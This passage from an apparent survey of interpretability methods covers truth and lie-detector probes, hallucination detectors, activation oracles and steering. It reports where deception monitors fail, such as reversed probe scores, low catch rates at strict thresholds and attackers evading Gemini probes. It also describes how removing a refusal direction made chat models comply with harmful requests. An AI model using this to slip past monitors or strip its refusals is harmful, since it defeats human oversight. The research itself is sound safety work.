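For honesty, Zou and colleagues preceded true statements with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. The resulting vector distinguished the two conditions with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. They then built a lie detector that adds up the scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. In one example, the model plays a student who got a D− and has thrown out the teacher's gradebook. The detector responded more strongly when the model claimed a B+ than when it admitted the D−, but it also responded to the phrase "say that I did better" in the honest reply, where the model was only talking about lying. They present these results as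 examples and leave a full evaluation to later work.

The honesty vector's training data has a weakness: every statement was true and only the instruction changed. The 90% accuracy therefore shows that the activations reveal which instruction the model received. Finding out whether the vector also detects a model that lies without being told to requires different tests.

### Readable but unused

A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses what the probe detects. Suppose the layer after our two-dimensional activations has a weight matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, −2). Both rows multiply the first coordinate by zero, so changing that coordinate from 0.5 to 2.5 doesn't affect the output. The probe still separates honest from dishonest texts perfectly. In a transformer, the same happens if no later layer reads the direction from the residual stream. Lee and colleagues therefore separate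 the claim that a model forms a representation from the claim that it uses that representation, and a probe alone can support only the first claim.

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Zou and colleagues did this in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B for utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate probe, but strengthening or suppressing its direction had little or no effect on the text the model wrote. The difference in means did best overall in their tests, which included removing the direction and checking whether accuracy fell.

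Marks and Tegmark found the same gap. They trained probes on statements about cities, then added the resulting directions to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference in means scored 0.77, although the two probes were about equally accurate on these statements. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the advantage varies between models.

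An effect on behaviour doesn't prove that a direction has the intended meaning, either. Marks and Tegmark built a direction from text unrelated to facts that differed only in how probable its last token was. It did worse than chance as a truth probe on some datasets, but adding it to the 13B model's activations on the false Spanish statements had an effect of 0.70. One likely reason is that true statements in that dataset were much more probable, with a correlation of 0.95.

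### Shuffled labels and held-out domains

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. With 5,000 numbers in each activation vector, a linear probe can separate 100 examples under almost any labelling, so its accuracy on those examples is little evidence that it has found the concept. Testing on new examples helps, but not if they reuse the same words or formats.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)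 warns that when selectivity is this low, it is unclear what the probe has learned. For labelling parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

The labels have to be shuffled in a way that controls for the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC in two models. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive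 example above a random negative one, so a score near 0 means that the probe separates the classes but ranks them the wrong way round.

Another control is to train on one domain and test on another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the two larger LLaMA-2 models using number comparisons, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", and got over 95% accuracy on translations of Spanish words. Training on statements together with their opposites usually improved transfer. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences may learn that "Beijing" and "China" are associated, and so misclassify "Beijing is not in China".

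Testing a probe on a new topic doesn't always show whether it has learned the concept. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history had an AUROC of 1.000 on geography and science. But all three domains used the same prompt template for lying, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned the template.

### How well do readings transfer?

Probes transfer very well in some tests and badly in others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025 on honest and dishonest instructions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception. It also cites an average AUROC of 0.376 outside the training domain, with wide variation, for four models after reinforcement learning.

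Scores below 0.5 suggest that the activations still contain the information but the probe's predictions are reversed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on contexts where the model complied scored near zero on deceptive contexts, while probes trained on both kinds reached 1.000.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and events in fiction, and each probe transferred well to the other four kinds. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so a general direction exists even though probes trained on a single domain don't recover it. However, steering a smaller Llama model with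 this general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while most of the domain-specific directions strengthened it.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines what lie detectors respond to, using 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or in one of 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Falsehoods told in a role count as lies in this study because they contradict what the same model says as an assistant.

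The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. In the first column, true answers follow the assistant's prompt and false ones follow a role's prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the second, both kinds of answer follow the role's prompt. In the third, the false answer satisfies a formatting instruction that the true answer violates.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer disobeys |
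|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' honesty vector | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The honesty vector scores fairly well in the second column, so it doesn't just recognise prompts. Its score of 0.069 in the third column means that it almost always rated the obedient false answer as more honest, as one might expect of a direction built from instructions. The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because its training data separated truth from obedience by including prompts that ordered the model to give wrong answers. The second column is better evidence, because the probe's training data didn't include the roles. Even so, there are probably other shortcuts. In another model,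 the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when the roles shared a prompt.

A direction can also change its meaning within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B and then told the model it was "opposite day". Within a few turns, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. They then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data and replayed a conversation in which the model claims to be conscious. Scores for general science questions stayed about the same, but scores for questions about the model's consciousness reversed. When two copies of a model argued the question from opposite sides, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and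 colleagues think this fits role-play better than a change in what the model knows. In either case, a probe checked on short prompts can be wrong later in a conversation.

A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold a monitor would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the records of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used a probe on that model's activations to detect falsified work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

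Probes are nevertheless useful enough that Google runs them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that the best probes perform about as well as having a language model check each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average helped. Sending the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores to a language model reduced errors further, but attackers who kept adapting their prompts still often got through.

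## What is gained by training a network on all of a model's activations?

An ordinary probe reads one layer at one token, so a researcher has to choose both. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) found that the best choice differs between models. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, a task called hallucination detection, and fitted a separate probe for every layer at each of the first three and last three tokens of the answer. On questions about film roles, the best layers were in the middle of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B but near the end of Qwen2.5 7B. The best tokens came early in the answer for Mistral and late for the other two. Probing Llama or Qwen at Mistral's best layer and token instead of their own lowered AUROC by about 0.07.

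The best token to probe also depends on the dataset. For Mistral, the first token gave a better probe than the last on trivia questions (0.800 against 0.768), but a slightly worse one on questions that came with a supporting passage (0.658 against 0.668). The best token even varies between answers. Hadas Orgad and colleagues had earlier found that the tokens that state the answer itself are especially informative, and these can be anywhere in a response. Finding them usually takes extra queries to a language model.

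### ACT-ViT

A network trained on all of a model's activations can learn which ones are useful, so there is no need to choose a position beforehand. For a response of N tokens from a model with L layers and D features per layer, the activations form an L × N × D block of numbers called the activation tensor. With 50 layers, 512 tokens and 4,096 features, this is about 105 million numbers, or 0.2 gigabytes at two bytes each.

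Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat the tensor as an image, with layers as its height, tokens as its width, and the D features in place of a pixel's red, green and blue values. Their detector, ACT-ViT, first shrinks the image to 8 rows and 100 columns. Each row covers a group of neighbouring layers and keeps the group's largest value for each token and feature. If a token's feature has the values 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.9 in a group of four layers, only 1.5 remains.

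Next, a linear adapter multiplies the features at every position by a matrix:

A_pooled → A_pooled W_M

Each language model M has its own adapter, with D rows and D′ columns, where D′ is the same for all models. The adapters can turn Qwen's 3,584 features and Llama's 4,096 into vectors of equal length. They can also help match the models' coordinates, since reordering features is a matrix multiplication. Within one model, the same adapter works for every layer because all layers share the residual stream.

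The last part is a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. It cuts the grid into patches, encodes each patch and its position as a vector, and combines these vectors through attention. It then outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The same transformer is used for all the language models, and both it and the adapters are trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect.

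The experiments covered 15 combinations of three language models and five datasets: trivia, film roles, the sentiment of film reviews, and multi-step questions with and without a supporting passage. The table gives the AUROC for each model, averaged over the datasets.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the best single position | 0.798 | 0.817 | 0.859 |
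| Multilayer perceptron on the pooled tensor | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.836 |
| ACT-ViT, trained separately on each combination | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.890 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on all 15 together | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.896 |

The jointly trained ACT-ViT beat the best earlier method on 14 of the 15 combinations, by 0.028 on average over all 15. The separately trained version gained 0.017, so more than half of the improvement doesn't depend on sharing data between models. The multilayer perceptron received the same pooled tensor as ACT-ViT but did worse than the single-position probe on 14 combinations, so having more activations wasn't enough by itself.

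*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) applies attention to all layers, but only at the last token. On answers generated without random sampling, this raised AUROC by 0.001 to 0.025 over a linear probe on the last layer. For two of the five language models, a simpler method scored higher than both.

### New datasets and new models

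Bar-Shalom and colleagues also left out one combination of language model and dataset at a time, trained ACT-ViT on the other 14 and tested it on the missing one. It beat the best method based on output probabilities, which needs no training, in 13 of 15 cases. But the training data still included the other two language models' answers to the same dataset, so ACT-ViT had trained on that dataset, though not on the tested language model's answers to it.

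ACT-ViT beat the probes in 13 of 15 cases on a new language model when only an adapter was trained and the vision transformer was kept fixed. Training the adapter still requires labelled answers from the new model, though possibly fewer. In a related test on Mistral, which had been included in the earlier training, ACT-ViT used 1,000 labelled answers from a held-out dataset and beat a probe trained on 10,000.

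Training on all 15 combinations took less than three hours on one GPU, and scoring an answer takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second. Collecting labels and storing activations require more resources. Pooling discards information, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues list as a limitation.

### CHARM

ACT-ViT uses the activation vectors at each token but not the attention scores between tokens. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a detector called CHARM. CHARM represents the prompt and response as a graph in which each token is a node, with an edge to every earlier token it attends to. Each edge holds one attention score for each head in each layer. Each node holds the token's attention to itself and, in some versions, its activations at one layer.

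CHARM drops an edge if all its scores are at or below 0.05. On one dataset, this left about 15,000 edges per graph, compared with 198,000 at a threshold of 0.001, and reduced memory use from 1,177 to 104 megabytes without hurting accuracy.

A graph neural network then updates each token's vector with messages from the tokens it attends to. Each message depends on both tokens' vectors, the attention scores between them, and whether the earlier token belongs to the prompt or the response. After the last update, CHARM either scores each token separately or averages over the tokens to score the whole response.

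This design can reproduce an older method, Lookback Lens, which computes the following ratio for each head:

P / (P + R)

P is a response token's average attention to the prompt, and R is its average attention to earlier response tokens. With P = 0.03 and R = 0.01, the ratio P / (P + R) is 0.75. A low ratio can be a sign that the model is making too little use of the prompt. Frasca and colleagues prove that a single round of messages can approximate this ratio as closely as desired, and CHARM can also learn other patterns.

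The table shows AUROC. The first two tasks score individual tokens, and their prompts contained the relevant facts. The last three tasks score whole responses.

| Task | Best activation probe | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and layer-24 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| News summaries | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Film roles | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
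| Gender bias in resolving pronouns | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Mathematics | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

Adding activations made results worse when the facts were in the prompt, but improved them on pronouns and mathematics. Frasca and colleagues suggest that when a model misuses a text it was given, attention already carries most of the signal, so adding activations mainly encourages overfitting. The graph mattered most when the facts were in the prompt. Removing it lowered AUROC from 0.754 to 0.708 on news summaries, but only from 0.817 to 0.806 on mathematics, where the best version used a later layer.

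### How much of the tensor is needed?

In autumn 2026, two other groups compared ACT-ViT with much smaller summaries of the same activations. *ACTMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) averages neighbouring features until 128 remain and pools the layers to 32 rows. It replaces the list of tokens with 12 statistics, such as the average over each quarter of the answer, the value at the last token and the overall slope. The resulting map, ActMap, has 49,152 numbers, compared with 3.3 million in ACT-ViT's pooled tensor.

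Averaged over 12 combinations of models and tasks, ActMap's AUROC was 0.825 and ACT-ViT's was 0.823. The setup favored ACT-ViT, because Dardini and Calegari tried 24 configurations of it for each combination and used a single configuration of their own classifier.

Dardini and Calegari also removed parts of ActMap to see what mattered. For Qwen3 8B on trivia questions, the full map scored 0.886, and a map built only from the last tokens scored 0.879. Replacing the vision transformer with logistic regression on the full map gave 0.877, and replacing it with a multilayer perceptron gave 0.892, so the vision transformer wasn't needed. The perceptron in the ACT-ViT experiments probably did badly because it had far more inputs to learn from. A single average vector from the final layer scored 0.754. They take this as evidence that the pattern across layers matters, but the final layer is often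 a poor place to probe, and they didn't test the best single layer.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) did test it in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*. Their method, LOTUS, records each feature's maximum and its 5th and 95th percentiles over the tokens of an answer, and the same percentiles of its change from one layer to the next. It does this for nine consecutive layers, compresses the results to 896 numbers and passes them to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. LOTUS beat ACT-ViT on six of eight combinations of dataset and language model, although two of the differences were below 0.002. ACT-ViT won the other two, both on TriviaQA, the largest dataset.

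When Sharma and colleagues instead used all 896 features from the best single layer, AUROC stayed within 0.013 of the full method's on all four combinations they tried. One well-chosen layer, summarised over all tokens, therefore contains most of the information these detectors use, and the main benefit of reading the whole tensor is not having to search for that layer.

ACT-ViT needs much more storage than LOTUS. For about 100,000 answers to TriviaQA questions, ACT-ViT needs 532 to 608 gigabytes at its standard size of 100 tokens, and 106 to 122 gigabytes at 20 tokens, the size used in the comparison. LOTUS needs 29 to 33 gigabytes.

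### Splitting the data by question

Sharma and colleagues generated ten answers to each question, which makes the division into training and test data important. If 75% of the answers go into training at random, a question ends up on both sides with probability

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

A detector can then do well by remembering questions. If the model got an obscure question wrong in seven training answers, labeling the remaining three "wrong" will usually be correct, regardless of their content. Keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split prevents this. The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B under both splits, with HARP, another detector trained on activations, for comparison.

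| Detector | NQ-Open, split by question | NQ-Open, split by answer | TyDiQA, split by question | TyDiQA, split by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.677 | 0.810 | 0.799 | 0.918 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.791 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| LOTUS | 0.793 | 0.911 | 0.879 | 0.947 |

Splitting by answer raised every score. It also changed the comparison on NQ-Open, where LOTUS and ACT-ViT were nearly equal on new questions but far apart on familiar ones. The original ACT-ViT experiments took one answer per question from each model, so they didn't have this overlap between answers from the same model.

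A detector may do well even on new questions just by recognising which ones are difficult. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A detector that uses only the question would score 0.5 on this test. ACT-ViT scored between 0.785 and 0.835, so it detects something about the individual answer.

On all four combinations they tested, however, a jointly trained ACT-ViT scored 0.022 to 0.051 lower than separately trained ones. The advantage of joint training in the original experiments may therefore depend on which models and datasets are combined.

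Both groups found that detectors don't transfer to a new model without alignment. ActMap has the same shape for every model, but a detector trained on two models scored 0.510 on a third, which is close to chance. Transferring a detector between the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3 worked no better. LOTUS detectors also transferred badly at first. Sharma and colleagues then ran the source and target models on the same texts and fitted a linear map between their features, without correctness labels. With this map, a transferred detector came within 0.018 to 0.060 of one trained on the target model. This supports the idea behind ACT-ViT's adapters, that a linear map can bring different models' activations into rough agreement.

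Changing the task can be just as damaging. ActMap detectors trained on trivia still scored 0.837 on another set of factual questions, but those trained on short answers scored 0.512 on the accuracy of news summaries.

### Probes in use

A company that monitors its own model can label data for that model, so it has less need for a detector that transfers between models, but the detector must still handle whatever users type. Kramár and colleagues found that better designs let Google's Gemini probes handle long prompts, but that doing well across other conditions, such as multi-turn conversations, also required varied training data.

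People can use a hallucination detector to choose which answers to check. Dardini and Calegari measured what share of Qwen3 8B's trivia answers could skip review if 5% of the skipped answers could be wrong. The share was 18.3% with ActMap, 14.3% with ACT-ViT, and 6.2% with a simple measure of uncertainty in the output probabilities. On news summaries, no method let a useful share skip review at that error rate. Dardini and Calegari warn that the detectors' probabilities become unreliable when correct answers are much rarer in use than in training.

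### Asking a language model about activations

Each of these detectors answers a single question, chosen before training. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a more flexible method called LatentQA. They fine-tuned a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The training questions were about the system prompt, the hidden instructions for how an assistant should behave.

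Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider range of tasks. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned with LoRA. Its prompt names the layer the activations came from, contains one placeholder token (a question mark) for each activation vector, and ends with a question such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the vectors are added to the residual stream at the placeholders:

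h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the vector from the model under study, and ‖·‖ denotes length. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10), then h has length 5, so v is rescaled to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives h′ = (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle take vectors from different layers, whose lengths can vary widely. Pan and colleagues had replaced h with v, but Karvonen and colleagues found that this made activations grow too large during training.

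They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three types:

- questions about the system prompt, taken from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in the original text

The last type needs no human labels, so any text can supply more examples. Training an oracle took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

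The main tests used models fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method based on the model's internals did so 4% of the time. In another, a version of Llama followed instructions hidden in encoded text, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles' training data contained no activations from fine-tuned models. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, counting those that only prompt the model, on three of four tasks.

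### Reading or guessing?

A correct answer doesn't prove that an oracle has extracted anything from the activations beyond the input text. Activations contain information about nearby words, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any language model could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this process, known as text inversion. It also found that the public Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and tended to confidently make things up when pressed for details.

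One check is to ask the oracle for facts that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. Details such as that person's favourite food had to come from what the model had learned. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to 14% for a fully trained oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. The oracles recovered far fewer facts than the fine-tuned models, which could state over 80% of them when asked directly.

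*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) added a check that keeps the words fixed and changes the text before them. For example, the words "so the answer is 12" might follow two different problems. An oracle that receives only the activations of those words should describe the two cases differently, because attention has carried information from the earlier text into them. If its descriptions are the same, it is probably just reconstructing the words.

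Bauer and colleagues also had a language model write training questions. It split another model's written reasoning in two and asked questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. They also used activations from five layers instead of one, trained on text written by the model itself, and inserted the activations more strongly. Together, these changes raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, and their measure of avoiding invented claims from 68.8% to 84.6%. They nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and say that the new oracles still invent details frequently.

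Accuracy can also understate how well an oracle distinguishes cases. On one test for flattery, the original Qwen oracle had an accuracy of only 50% because it tended to answer "no" to everything, but ranking the cases by how strongly it leaned towards "yes" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Repeating a question also helps identify reliable answers. In the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, but when at least eight of ten agreed, they were right 94.3% of the time. Only 19.4% of the cases met that condition.

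Oracles can also be compared with models that read the text. On the task of explaining why Qwen3 8B was about to change its line of reasoning, an oracle given the last 50 activations scored 2.10 out of 5, slightly better than Qwen reading the full text. With only the final activation, it scored 1.26. But Bauer and colleagues once trained a model to read the text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence, and even if it holds up, an oracle could still show where a model stores information.

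On narrow tasks with labelled examples, oracles could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. They are more useful for open questions, or when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

The newest approach uses no questions in its main training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description has to carry information about the activation to score well. The descriptions grew more informative over training, and AI agents that used them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model outperformed agents with other tools. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every detail in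 the description is true, because a false detail may do little harm to the rebuilt activation.

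## How does editing activations change a model's behaviour?

Steering a model means changing its activations while it runs, so that the rest of the forward pass continues from the changed values. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare steering with fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. They rate steering as easy to reverse because stopping the edit restores the original model.

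Most methods edit the residual stream after a chosen layer. The edit stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it, and attention passes its effects on to later tokens.

### Adding and removing a direction

The simplest edit adds a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength m:

h′ = h + m v

A positive m strengthens the concept and a negative m weakens it. In our two-dimensional example, the honesty direction is v = (2, 0), and the probe's threshold is 1.5 on the first number. With m = −1, the honest activation (2.2, 1.4) becomes (0.2, 1.4), which the probe classifies as dishonest.

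We can also remove the direction completely. If u is v scaled to length 1, here (1, 0), then u · h is the amount of the direction in h, and we subtract exactly that amount:

h′ = h − (u · h) u

For (2.2, 1.4) the amount is 2.2, and the result is (0, 1.4).

The two results are similar only because 2.2 happens to be close to 2. If an input lacks the concept, such as (0, 1.4), removal leaves it unchanged, but subtraction turns it into (−2, 1.4). This is further in the dishonest direction than any of our four example texts, and later layers may react unpredictably to a value they rarely receive. If an input has a lot of the concept, such as (5, 1.4), subtraction turns it into (3, 1.4), which still counts as honest. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises fixed additions because they ignore how much of the behaviour is already present, so the strength alone doesn't determine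 the result.

Removal assumes that zero means the concept is absent. If dishonest texts averaged 5 on the first coordinate and honest ones 7, removal would move both groups to 0, far from either average. One can instead set the coordinate to its average over texts without the concept, which is 0.5 in our earlier example.

Researchers often add a vector at a single layer, but they tend to remove a direction at every layer and token, because otherwise a later layer can add it back to the residual stream. Removing a direction completely also doesn't require choosing a strength, as adding a vector does. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues removed a refusal direction this way, and chat models then complied with harmful requests they would normally have refused.

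### Conditional and trained edits

A condition restricts the edit to inputs that need it:

h′ = h + m v if w · h > t, otherwise h′ = h

Here w is a probe's direction and t is its threshold. If we subtract (2, 0) only when the first number is above 1.5, then (2.2, 1.4) changes and (0, 1.4) doesn't. The probe can also detect a different concept from the one being steered. For example, a probe for harmful requests could switch on a refusal vector. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of this kind. CAST has an on/off gate at each layer, while DSAS multiplies the steering strength by a probe's estimated probability. At a probability of 0.7, we would subtract (1.4, 0) instead of (2, 0).

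Instead of computing an edit from examples of a concept, one can train it. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, keeps the model's weights fixed and learns the following edit, called LoReFT:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along them, and Wh + b gives the coordinates that should replace them. With only one direction, R = (1, 0), different values of W and b reproduce the edits above:

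| Edit | W | b | (2.2, 1.4) becomes | (0, 1.4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed amount | (1, 0) | −2 | (0.2, 1.4) | (−2, 1.4) |
| Remove the direction | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1.4) |
| Set it to the dishonest average | (0, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1.4) | (0.5, 1.4) |
| Copy the second coordinate | (0, 1) | 0 | (1.4, 1.4) | (1.4, 1.4) |

R, W and b are trained by gradient descent on the ordinary next-token loss, using examples of the desired output, so there is no separate strength to set. The researcher chooses which layers to edit and how many tokens to edit at the beginning and end of the prompt. Because that number is fixed, the edit doesn't take more computation on a longer prompt. In a stream of width 4,096, an edit along one direction has 8,193 trained numbers.

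LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. *ReFT* reports the best results of any parameter-efficient fine-tuning method on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding. It also tested arithmetic, but does not claim the best results there.

### The founding experiments

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduces Activation Addition, which makes a steering vector from only two short prompts. The method runs the model on a pair such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same length, and subtracts the second prompt's activations at one layer from the first's. It then adds the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at the first few tokens of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, normally continued with an insult.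 With the love vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Examples like this one were selected as the best of three attempts.

They also measured how often steering worked, using a vector made from the word "weddings" and an empty prompt. With the vector added at the sixth layer, where it worked best, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also improved the model's predictions on wedding-related sentences from the web and left its predictions on other sentences about as good as before. A later revision of the paper added tests on Llama 3 8B, which gave negative film reviews a positive continuation 67% of the time with steering and 42% without, though steering made the text somewhat less fluent.

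Truthfulness was the target of Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They edited the outputs of individual attention heads, before these enter the residual stream. First they trained a probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many probes were no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% on held-out answers. They then edited the 48 heads with the best probes, at each token the model generated:

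x′ = x + α σ θ

Here x is the head's output, θ points from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ. The main setting was α = 15, a shift of 15 standard deviations.

A model can be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment", so Li and colleagues multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers, and the table gives the results as percentages. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

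| Model | Truthful, before | Truthful, steered | Truthful × informative, before | Truthful × informative, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 45.1 | 30.5 | 42.3 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 66.6 | 32.5 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 88.6 | 51.5 | 74.0 |

Vicuna gained 33 points in truthfulness but only 22.5 in the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Alpaca's share hardly changed, so most of its gain came from better answers rather than evasion.

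Steering along a random direction had almost no effect on LLaMA-7B (31.2), and the probe's own direction had much less effect than the difference in means (34.8 against 42.3), a gap that Marks and Tegmark also found. The directions and settings from TruthfulQA also worked on other questions, raising multiple-choice accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 46.6% to 51.3%. But when each method could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, steering gave a combined score of 43.5, putting the questions in the prompt as worked examples gave 49.5, and doing both gave 51.4.

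In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues extended the idea to seven behaviours, including sycophancy. Later papers usually call the method CAA and cite it as Rimsky et al. (2024). CAA replaces the single pair of prompts with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once ending with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the other letter, and CAA averages the difference in activations at that letter across all the questions. If the sycophantic answer is "A" about as often as "B", the difference due to the letters themselves cancels out. CAA then adds the resulting vector to the activations at every token after the user's prompt. The researchers tried every layer and found that layer 13 worked best in the 7B model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

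The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behaviour, over 50 held-out questions.

| Behaviour | m = −1 | No steering | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction or changes | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy, but adding the vector also reduced it slightly. In free-form answers from the 7B model, though, subtraction reduced sycophancy and addition increased it, as intended. On a scale up to 10, GPT-4 rated the answers' sycophancy at 0.26 with subtraction, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with addition. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. The average effect was small,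 and the answers were never very sycophantic by this measure.

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on the sycophantic answers. The model learned to choose these answers in multiple-choice questions, but its free-form answers scored 0.00 for sycophancy, so the steering vector generalised better than fine-tuning in this case. Subtracting the vector also slightly improved the TruthfulQA score, as expected if some false answers come from agreeing with popular misconceptions.

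### Choosing the strength

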